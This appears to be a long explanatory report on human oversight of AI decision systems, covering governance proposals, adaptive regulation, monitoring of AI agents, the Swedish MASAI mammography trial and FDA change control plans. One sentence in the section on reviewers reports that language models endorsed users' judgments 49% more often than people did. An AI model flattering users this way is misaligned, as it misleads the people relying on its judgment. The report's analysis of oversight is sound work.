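If people and the tool will work together, the agency must also show that the combination works. It would first run quick experiments with laypeople to find problems, then test the people who will do the job, and monitor their overrides after launch. Green found no policy that required such tests before deployment.

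In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and must get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required a similar process for surveillance technology since 2018. A city department must report on the technology's uses and effects, discuss the report at an open meeting, and get the city council's approval. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments, and explains how the final version responds to them.

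Nobody has tested the whole proposal, though parts of it exist elsewhere. The demand for evidence is its strongest part, because an agency can learn fairly cheaply that its reviewers miss most of a tool's errors. Public approval protects unpopular groups less reliably. A council might approve a fraud model that harasses benefit claimants, so protecting these groups depends heavily on who decides which uses to ban. Approval also covers only the version that the agency tested, and a retrained model may behave differently.

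The default to human decisions is also open to dispute, since Coglianese and Lai want agencies to justify it. Green answers that an agency that rejects a tool can still reform the human process in other ways. That is true, but the agency should then have to show that those reforms work too.

### The people around the reviewer

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) accepts that oversight is often unreliable but thinks researchers have focused too much on the reviewer and the screen. Banks draws on Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through interactions with other people. If so, a reviewer who works alone with a machine may slowly lose the ability to judge its output. Precise scores and fluent text may discourage professionals from asking a colleague. One study Banks cites found that leading language models endorsed their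 users' judgments 49% more often than people did, and that users preferred the models that did this.

An agency that accepted this argument would give reviewers time to discuss difficult cases and regular contact with the developers and the people their decisions affect. Banks argues for this without testing it. Talking to colleagues helps when they notice different things, but two caseworkers with the same training may well accept the same plausible error. Contact with developers has a clearer benefit, because a reviewer who sees the same mistake every week can get the tool changed instead of correcting each case.

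Better relationships would not answer all of Green's objections. If a use of facial recognition is unjust even when every match is correct, skilled and well-supported reviewers only make that use harder to challenge.

### How much oversight, and of what kind

Other recent designs address how much oversight a system needs and when that should change. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches the level of oversight to risk. *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)* (Engin, 2025, revised March 2026) replaces fixed categories with continuous scales. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for documenting who oversees what. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) uses statistics to adjust the AI's authority as evidence arrives.

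| Design | What it takes in | What it decides | What makes it change | How far anyone has tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandikatla and Radeljić | The possible harm from a use | Whether people command, approve or monitor | A new risk assessment | Argued, with examples from the literature |
| Engin | The AI's authority and autonomy, and who is accountable | Which governance requirements apply | Crossing a threshold on a scale | Argued, with case studies |
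| Gaube and colleagues | Tasks, risks, roles and warning signs | Who monitors and who may intervene | What the monitoring finds | Filled in for four example uses |
| Dixon | Evidence on current conditions and the AI's record | How much weight the AI's advice gets | Each new observation | Simulated, and replayed on past market data |

Under the risk-based design, an organisation describes what a system will do, rates the risk, and picks a form of oversight to match. People monitor low-risk systems ("on the loop") and approve the output of riskier ones ("in the loop"). In the most sensitive uses, people have final authority over the system and its objectives ("in command"). In a clinical trial, for instance, software might process reports of non-serious side effects by itself and send the doubtful ones to staff, while a researcher would check its selection of patients.

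Reserving human review for serious cases is a sensible way to ration staff time, but it assumes that adding a reviewer reduces risk, which may be false when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer. It also depends on classifying cases correctly. If the software wrongly labels a side effect as non-serious, the report may never reach anyone who could correct the label.

Engin argues that categories such as "in the loop" miss gradual change. A diagnostic tool that once marked suspicious areas on a scan may come to write the preliminary diagnosis, while a doctor still signs the report. HAIG tracks such changes on three scales: how much authority the AI has over the decision, how independently it works, and how people and institutions share responsibility. At certain points on these scales, the old oversight is no longer enough and the requirements change.

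A system's position is hard to measure. Engin acknowledges that the three scales do not correspond to simple measurements and that nobody has followed the framework through real deployments over time. An agency could use rough substitutes, such as the minutes a reviewer spends on each case and the share of recommendations the reviewer overrides. A sharp fall in both could mean that reviewers now defer to the system in practice, or that the system has improved, so the agency would also have to check whether reviewers still catch the remaining errors.

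The template by Gaube and colleagues came out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, law and related fields. It divides oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, someone such as a radiologist corrects the output for a particular patient. In the systemic layer, developers or safety officers study many cases together and retrain or redesign the system. The compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. For each layer, the organisation records what people monitor, how they assess risk, and what authority and means they have to respond.

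Filling in such a form can reveal gaps. When the researchers tried it on a hiring system, they found two people formally responsible for oversight, each of whom could leave the work to the other. They also tried it on air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These were exercises on paper, and the researchers did not measure whether oversight made harm less likely or less severe, which is how they define effective oversight.

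DWP hides from its employees which requests for Universal Credit advances the model has flagged, so they cannot notice that it keeps flagging older claimants whose requests turn out to be honest. Only the analysts in the systemic layer can see that pattern, so correcting it depends on how often they look for it and whether they can get the model changed.

*Toward a Standards Framework for Hybrid Intelligence Governance* (Alibašić, 2026) proposes standards for decisions that people and AI systems make together. They cover how a system presents its output and uncertainty, how people and machines divide tasks and escalate problems, and who is responsible for the result. This proposal too is untested. Its main scope also excludes systems that act first and offer human review afterwards, as many high-volume systems do. One example is bank fraud software that blocks a payment until the customer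 appeals.

### Authority that shifts with the evidence

Dixon tested a design in which the AI gains and loses authority continuously. The setting is investment. An AI system recommends one action, and a process that the organisation has independently validated recommends another. The organisation takes a weighted average of the two:

action = α × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation).

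The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the AI's authority. Suppose the AI recommends putting 80% of a fund in shares, the reference process recommends 40%, and α is 0.25. The fund then puts 50% in shares.

The organisation sets α partly on the basis of conditions that it cannot observe directly, such as whether the market is calm or under stress. It keeps a running estimate and updates it by Bayes' rule. If it puts the chance of a calm market at 75%, and the AI's reading of new information gives 30% to calm and 70% to stress, the new estimate is

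P(calm) = (0.30 × 0.75) / (0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.25) = 0.225 / 0.400 ≈ 56%.

Dixon measures the danger of acting on such an estimate with Belief-at-Risk, which combines how uncertain the estimate is, how abruptly it has changed, and how much loss it implies. The policy chooses the α with the best expected result over time, after penalties for Belief-at-Risk, other risks, departing from the reference process, and the cost of intervening. A cautious organisation can give the AI less authority, without altering the AI, by raising the penalty on Belief-at-Risk. When Dixon varied only the AI's stated confidence, α stayed the same.

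Dixon ran 100 simulations for each of four levels of AI quality and compared the policy with five simpler ones. Dixon's policy scored best when the AI was unstable, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly moved decisions back towards the reference process did slightly better. The scores may favour Dixon's policy because they measure the kind of objective it is designed to optimise. On investment performance alone, it tied for the best average rank with a rule based on the AI's stated confidence.

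The replay of past market data is more troubling. As Dixon improved the AI's evidence from deliberately degraded to its original quality, the AI's authority, α, rose from 0.262 to 0.761, but the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from 1.540 to −0.077. In another replay with highly reliable AI outputs, the AI alone had a ratio of 1.556 and the governed portfolio only 0.393. Dixon uses the replay to check whether authority moves in the intended direction, which it does, and does not claim to have found a profitable strategy. Still, the decisions got worse as the AI gained authority, which defeats the purpose of giving it more.

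The design would also need changes before a court or a welfare agency could use it. Averaging two recommendations works for a fund but not for a judge, who must either detain someone or not. The court or agency could instead let α stand for the share of cases that the machine decides alone, which would turn the design into a referral rule that adjusts as results come in. It would then need to know how those decisions turned out. A fund can get this information from the market every day, but a welfare agency often never gets it.

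### Rules written to be revised

Public rules usually change slowly, and someone has to be accountable for the changes. In *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener distinguish two ways of building change into a rule. With discretionary adaptation, an agency commits to reviewing the rule later and then decides what to do. With automatic adaptation, the rule specifies in advance how it will change if the evidence reaches a certain point.

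Scheduled review is the usual discretionary instrument, and Canada uses it for its rules on automated government decisions. A fixed date makes a review harder to forget, but it may fall long after a tool has begun to fail. Agencies also miss review dates, as happened even in the air pollution programme that McCray, Oye and Petersen studied. A review date is therefore more useful if someone outside the agency can enforce it.

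An evidence trigger starts a review, or suspends a system, when a measurement crosses a set threshold. Choosing that threshold is partly a statistical problem. For example, a regulator might tolerate an error rate of 5%, have auditors check 200 random decisions a month, and suspend the tool if they find 16 or more errors. If the true rate has doubled to 10%, the trigger has an 86% chance of detecting the problem in the first month. If the rate is still an acceptable 5%, the chance of a false alarm is about 4% in any one month and 42% over a year. A higher threshold would prevent some false alarms but would leave a failing tool in use for longer. Larger samples would reduce both problems, as would a rule that a first alarm leads to a bigger audit before any suspension.

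An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends permission to use a system unless somebody renews it. If nobody acts, the system stops, whereas it would keep running after a missed review. But permission can be renewed even if nobody has learned anything. The US Congress put an end date on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Expiry dates also become less effective once an agency has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, because it can no longer do without the tool.

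In a supervised trial, or sandbox, a regulator lets an organisation use a new system on a limited scale for a limited time, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial firms in 2016. Sandboxes can produce evidence from real decisions before most people are exposed to the system. The results may make the system look better than it is, since the organisations volunteer and everyone involved is paying unusual attention. A useful trial needs a comparison group, and it needs a rule for stopping early because the people in it bear the risk.

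A change plan lets a developer make specified updates without a new application each time, if each update passes tests the regulator has already approved. American regulators use such plans for medical devices that contain AI. The plans suit changes that a developer can foresee, such as retraining on new data, but offer little help with unexpected failures.

All of these instruments create uncertainty. A hospital that has to buy software and train its staff may put off a useful tool if the rules could change next year. Changing the rules can also be unfair, because two claimants in identical circumstances may get different results a few months apart. Advance notice and transition periods help the hospital more than the claimants.

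Another drawback is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the organisations it is supposed to control. Every revision gives those organisations another chance to lobby, and they usually hold most of the data. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, point to the Basel II banking rules, which required large banks to disclose their internal risk models. Regulators lacked the technical ability to check whether the models did what the banks claimed, and the consequences became visible in the 2008 financial crisis.

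Triggers that automatically suspend a system leave less room for lobbying when the evidence comes in, but an organisation can manipulate the measurement. For example, if too many successful appeals would suspend its system, it can make appealing harder. Independent auditors who choose their own random samples are harder to fool. It may be best to make suspension automatic and resumption discretionary, so that the public stays protected if no one acts, and the official who restarts the system has to defend that choice.

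### When software acts faster than people can review

AI agents are programs that plan and carry out a series of actions, often passing parts of the work to other programs. If a person had to approve every action, the agents would lose most of their speed, or the person would approve actions without checking them. Gaube and colleagues accept that people may not be able to oversee systems of several interacting agents in real time.

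Engin and colleagues propose institutions that oversee AI systems continuously. They argue that a parliament that examines a system only once a session is working from out-of-date information. Under their proposal, algorithms would monitor the decisions and flag those that need human judgment, while people would remain responsible for the results. They also reserve a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human must be answerable, however capable the machine, because anyone who exercises public authority must be open to sanction or removal. An agency can audit a machine's output, but that doesn't give the public anyone to hold responsible.

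No one has tested the proposal in a trial, and it shifts much of the risk to the algorithm that picks cases for human review. Suppose that agents take a million actions a day, of which 200 are harmful, and that the monitor sends 1,000 actions to people. Reviewing these at five minutes each would take about eleven full-time staff. If the monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions, 20 a day still go through without review. DWP's remedy of checking a random sample would hardly help, because a daily sample of 1,000 unflagged actions would include a harmful one only about once every 50 days.

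An agency could plant harmful test actions to measure how many the monitor misses, though this only covers the kinds of harm its testers have thought of. Keeping the approval step or adding a delay would be safer for actions that nobody could undo, such as deleting records or evicting a tenant. People can then concentrate on a small number of actions, and the agents can still act quickly on the rest.

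Review after the event also requires a record of what happened. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) sets out a six-part record for each decision: its context, its logic, its links to other systems, signs of its quality, any human override, and its timing. For example, if a fraud system gives a payment a risk score of 0.72 and the threshold for review is 0.75, the payment goes through. An investigator who later learns that the payment was fraudulent needs to know the score, the threshold, and why someone thought that threshold suitable for this kind of payment.

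Solozobov designed a record format with six parts and compared, on paper, how much of it four types of system can complete. Software that follows fixed rules can complete five parts by design. Systems that combine rules with machine learning can complete some, and machine learning with human review can complete fewer. Solozobov predicts that agents cannot complete any, because their decisions emerge from many small steps, the records are scattered among different companies' systems, and it is often unclear who was responsible for which step. Nobody has yet checked this prediction against real logs.

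The same work proposes monitoring that doesn't depend on knowing whether decisions were right. An agency would watch for changes in the data going into a system, how long decisions take, and how often people override them. This could give early warning where the outcome takes months to emerge or never does. The agency would still have to investigate a sample of cases to find out what a change in the override rate meant.

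## Breast-cancer screening in Sweden

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 months to two years. Researchers in southern Sweden used this programme to test whether an algorithm could safely decide how many radiologists look at each mammogram. They could count the tumours that radiologists missed because such a tumour usually keeps growing until the woman notices it, and her diagnosis then goes into a cancer registry.

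European guidelines favour standard double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. In Skåne, where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment. Difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists jointly decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's first report (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is a modest gain for twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Double reading also misses tumours. In 20% to 30% of interval cancers, those found between screening rounds, the previous mammogram showed highly suspicious signs.

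### How the trial divided the work

The trial is called MASAI, for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence. It used Transpara, a program by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, which developed it with more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. Mammograms in the AI group went through four steps:

1. Transpara gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The company had calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score.
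2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two.
3. The radiologist, who could see the score, read the images. For scores of 8 to 10 the program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had instructions to turn the marks on only after reading the images without them.
4. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her, or sent the case to a consensus meeting. For the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, labelled 10H, the instruction was to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

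The machine never decided a case alone. When the software failed to produce a score, the examination went to standard double reading.

Showing radiologists the score before they read the images goes against the usual advice on automation bias. Lång and colleagues did it deliberately. They expected that radiologists who knew cancer was rare among low scores would raise fewer false alarms, and that those who knew it was common among high scores would miss fewer tumours. The first 40,000 women in the AI group show how sharply the scores separated them:

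| Risk score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Even among women with a score of 10, screening found no cancer in 13 out of 14. A second opinion is therefore worth more for these women than for women with low scores, which is consistent with the expected-loss rule.

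Radiologists often disagreed with the program. Of the 490 women labelled 10H, they recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. If they had recalled the other 301, false alarms in the AI group could have risen by almost half.

It is unclear whether anyone needs to read the mammograms with the lowest scores. Radiologists found six cancers among the examinations scored 1 to 7, and reading them took about 600 hours at the rate of 50 an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. Christiane Kuhl, a German radiologist, told AuntMinnieEurope in an article sponsored by the imaging company Hologic that AI should read screening mammograms by itself and pass on only the positive ones. But about a quarter of the recalls after single reading in MASAI were for symptoms that women had reported, such as a lump, and a program that analyzes only the images cannot take those into account. A clinic could handle reported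 symptoms separately. The legal position of a machine that clears patients without a radiologist is harder to resolve, and Lång and colleagues give it as one reason for leaving the decision to radiologists.

Risk scores can also lead to further checks after a normal result. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, describes research at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm that used AI to identify women with a raised risk of a missed cancer despite a normal-looking mammogram. These women could then have an MRI scan, which finds more tumours but takes too many resources to offer to everyone.

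### What the trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read for. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main result, the rate of interval cancers over two years, in January 2026.

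| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than the group without AI, with seven more false alarms (772 compared with 765). The researchers counted readings but did not measure the time saved.

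The rise in sensitivity may partly reflect overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening found, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours, yet the AI group had 65 more diagnoses, with 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have come to light later, at the next screening or after the two years of follow-up. Others might never have harmed anyone, but finding them still raises the measured sensitivity.

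The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Hernström and colleagues report no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, early growths that are especially likely to stay harmless, and the AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, against 6 in the other group. However, among invasive cancers, the least aggressive grade, grade I, increased the most, from 67 to 100. The next screening round should help distinguish early detection from overdiagnosis, because cancers found early in the first round should not appear in the second.

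### What non-inferiority establishes

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20 between AI-supported and standard screening. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit was below 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the criterion for non-inferiority.

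The result does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1 (*p* = 0.41). In a group of this size, the data are compatible with a range from about 33 fewer interval cancers to about 17 more. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless reported that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers by 12%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives the same figure and correctly calls it non-significant. The AI group also had fewer aggressive interval cancers, 43 against 59, but these numbers are small and Gommers and colleagues present them only descriptively.

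The margin is also a value judgment. At the control group's rate, 20% more interval cancers would mean about one extra for every 2,800 women. Lång and colleagues say they chose the 20% margin by weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload. A programme with no shortage of radiologists might reasonably insist on a smaller margin, and would then need a larger trial.

Passing the test applies to the whole arrangement, including experienced radiologists, visible scores, delayed marks and a second reader for high scores. A clinic that bought the same software and dropped some of these could not rely on the result. Four other limits matter:

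- All the readings took place at one unit in Malmö, in a region with a low recall rate, and most of the radiologists had more than five years' experience.
- The trial tested one product, Transpara 1.7.0, with one make of mammography machine. By the time the main results appeared, that version had been in the trial for almost five years.
- It covered one screening round, so it cannot show how radiologists behave after years of working with the scores.
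- Interval cancers stand in for deaths, which take much longer to measure. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that the cost analysis was also unfinished.

Studies elsewhere found similar results, although with weaker designs. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, cancer detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at similar recall rates. PRAIM was observational, so women and radiologists in the two groups may have differed in other ways. It also handled automation bias differently. The program labelled some mammograms as normal, but it alerted radiologists to one it had rated suspicious only after they had cleared it.

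### Who would notice a worse version

Transpara has a CE mark, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The mark allows its maker to sell the software throughout the European Union, but it does not settle whether one radiologist is enough. For diagnostic software of this kind, a certification company known as a notified body assesses the manufacturer's evidence before the mark is granted. National authorities, such as Sweden's Medical Products Agency, then supervise products on the market, and manufacturers must monitor their products and report serious incidents.

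Incident reports are poorly suited to catching a gradual decline in the software's performance. Radiologists miss tumours without AI too, and each missed tumour in this workflow also got past a radiologist, so individual cases may not look like software failures. A decline would show up only if someone collected statistics.

The trial had such checks. Its researchers could have stopped it if cancer detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000 by the 80,000th woman, and they monitored the recall rate throughout. For use outside the trial, Lång and colleagues call for a system that monitors the algorithm's performance. They are also storing the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions of the algorithm on images with known outcomes. These tests would quickly expose a version that gives low scores to known cancers, but they can't show how radiologists will respond to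 the new scores.

Live monitoring is slow to detect a bad update. MASAI screened about 5,300 women a month. At a detection rate of 6.4 per 1,000, a programme of that size would find about 34 cancers a month. If a bad update reduced the rate to 5.0, the programme would find about 27, a drop that could easily be chance. Over a year, the totals would be about 410 and 320, a difference too large to dismiss as chance. Interval cancers would take at least two more years to count. A decline confined to one type of cancer would be even harder to detect. In MASAI, radiologists using AI found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be subtle on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the control group. That difference could be chance, but it is a reason to monitor cancer types separately.

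The distribution of scores gives a faster warning. In the trial, 7.2% of examinations got a score of 10, so a sudden change to 4% or 12% after an update would be visible within days. A stable share is weaker evidence that the AI still works properly, since it could be giving high scores to the wrong women.

### What screening authorities have decided

The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, advise programmes against replacing double reading with AI-supported single reading. They favour adding AI to double reading, but this does little to relieve the shortage of radiologists. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty. In MASAI, about 92% of women had a single reader supported by AI, which conflicts with the first recommendation.

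The timing explains much of this conflict. According to the European Commission's record of meetings, the panel decided its recommendations on AI in July 2023, just before MASAI published its first results. The recommendations were unchanged three years later, about five months after the main results came out. A rule requiring the panel to revisit its recommendations when large randomised trials report results would have reopened the question sooner.

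In Sweden, the National Board of Health and Welfare issues the national recommendation, most recently in *Screening för bröstcancer* (2023), and regional governments run the clinics. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial mejora la detección de cáncer de mama en Suecia* (2026) reports that several regions have adopted the trial's model. In Germany, AuntMinnieEurope reports that many radiologists use AI in the national programme without extra payment, because guidelines more than 20 years old do not forbid it. The Dutch Health Council advised in 2024 that preparations should begin, and the UK has set up a trial called EDITH because it wants evidence from its own population.

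### Loss of skill

Bainbridge's warning that automation erodes operators' skills may apply to radiologists too. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the evidence that AI helps doctors detect disease is strongest in colonoscopy and breast screening.

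*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compares colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers attribute the fall to doctors getting used to the software's help.

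Critics replied that other things had changed too. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. The study was also observational, and the patients may have differed between periods. The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI in the first. The doctors' skills may have declined so much that the software only partly made up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the later examinations may have been more rushed. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and three months is a short time for doctors who had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies to lose their skill. The results are a good reason to monitor doctors for a loss of skill, but they are not yet enough evidence to assume one.

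MASAI allows a rough check of whether radiologists lose skill when they use AI, because the same radiologists read with and without it. Subtracting the first report's totals from the final ones suggests that detection in the control group fell from 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 40,000 women to 4.6 among the remaining 13,000. In the AI group it rose from 6.1 to 7.2, which Hernström and colleagues think may reflect radiologists learning to use the tool. A loss of skill could explain the fall in the control group, and the trial would then overstate the advantage of AI. But only 59 cancers were detected in the later part of the control group, and the fall is well within the range of chance.

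How much a loss of unaided skill matters depends on what radiologists still have to do without help. In MASAI, they needed that skill when the software failed, which happened in fewer than 1% of examinations, and to recognise wrong scores, which could occur at any time. A programme could test for the loss by having radiologists still read a small random share of mammograms without AI, though they would then have to do some of the readings that AI had saved.

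Radiologists who read fewer mammograms also get less practice. The European guidelines suggest that each radiologist read between 3,500 and 11,000 a year. If everyone's workload fell by 44%, someone who now reads 5,000 would read about 2,800, so a programme may need to divide the work among fewer radiologists to stay within the guidelines. Beginners would also get less varied practice. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, so beginners in the AI group read only the high-scoring mammograms, where cancer is far more common than in ordinary screening. They would need extra practice on ordinary mammograms, with an experienced colleague checking their work.

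## Approval of AI medical devices in the United States

The MASAI trial tested one version of Transpara, and a later version could perform differently. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical devices companies may sell in the country, faces this problem with every AI device it authorises. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A manufacturer generally has to apply again to make a significant change. That works for a hip implant, but a software company may want to retrain its model several times a year, and each retraining can change which patients the model flags.

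The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most came through the 510(k) route for moderate-risk devices, in which the manufacturer shows its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Novel devices of low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

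Manufacturers can avoid the problem by locking the algorithm so that it cannot change in use. When FDA finalised its guidance on planned changes in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that all AI devices then on the market were locked. But a locked model can still perform worse over time as hospitals buy new scanners and see different patients.

### How a change plan works

In a 2019 discussion paper, FDA proposed another solution, change plans, which let manufacturers make updates that FDA has approved in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device, and FDA reviews them together. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out the three parts a plan should contain, and the current version,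 from August 2025, keeps them. Unlike the statute, this guidance is not binding.

A manufacturer works through four steps, the last of which FDA treats as part of the second:

1. **List of modifications.** The manufacturer describes each planned change specifically enough for someone to test it. It also states how often it expects to update the device, whether the software will update itself, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
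2. **Test protocol.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. If a new version fails and the cause lies in the planned change, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it.
3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, because one change can affect another.
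4. **Notice to users.** The label tells users that the device has a change plan. After an update, the manufacturer explains what changed, what data it used and how well the device now performs.

Fibresolve, a program made by the American company IMVARIA, has been through this process. It analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. If doctors cannot tell the disease from similar ones, the patient may need a surgical biopsy, which carries a risk of death. The FDA authorised the first version together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out. If any of these is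 missing, the program uses the first version instead.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. The new version correctly diagnosed three more patients with the disease and gave three fewer false alarms, which raised sensitivity from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The published totals imply that the versions disagreed about ten patients and that the new one was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in nine.

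The plan required the new version to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old version on either measure. The update passed easily, but the margin is generous. A 10-point drop from the first version's sensitivity of 41% would mean detecting about a quarter fewer patients. FDA's guidance limits how far such losses can add up by asking manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one.

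Reusing the same patients made the comparison cheap and precise. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for IMVARIA, argue that a new clinical study for every revision would be far less efficient, but they acknowledge that their test is not an independent validation. The cases date from 2005 to 2018, so the test cannot show how the program performs on current patients. A manufacturer that kept testing new versions on the same patients would also eventually find one that performed well on them by luck. This risk is small for a single update but larger under a plan that allows an update every year.

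### Changes that still need a new application

A significant change needs a new application if it is not in the plan, or if it is in the plan but the manufacturer did not follow the test protocol. Changing the plan itself generally needs one too. FDA's guidance illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Change allowed under its plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
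| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity | Predicting that a patient will become unstable before it happens |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on more phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using a heat-sensing camera, or releasing a version for patients |
| Ventilator-settings software | Retraining for a group of patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
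| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and support for more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

In the intensive-care example, the manufacturer retrains its model and finds that it can now give early warnings. This may be a valuable improvement, but the plan contains no test for it, so there is no agreed standard for how well it must work. The ventilator example shows a stricter limit, because the manufacturer makes exactly the change it promised and loses permission only because it checked the result differently than planned.

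If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the law generally treats the device as "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop its sale. The agency will also consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go.

### How many manufacturers use change plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a study in JAMA Health Forum, counted the plans that FDA had authorised. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, they identified 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a change plan. They then checked what the public records disclosed about each plan:

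| Element | Share of plans whose public record reported it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Test protocol | 83% |
| Notice to users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

Among the plans that included a notice to users, 70% used changes to the label or instructions, 33% used messages in the software, 30% used direct correspondence and 18% used release notes. A changed label is the easiest of these for a busy doctor to miss. Just over half of these plans used more than one method.

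FDA reviews the full plan, but the public summary can leave out trade secrets, so an element missing from the public record may still be in the plan. A hospital has to rely on what is public, and for more than a quarter of the plans it could not find all four elements there.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" for improving devices. Their study measured what manufacturers submitted and disclosed, so it cannot show whether patients fared better when a device had a plan. An unused plan counts the same as one that has led to five good updates. The study also does not explain why so few manufacturers have plans. Some may not intend any changes significant enough to need one, while others may find it easier to apply again when they want to make a change.

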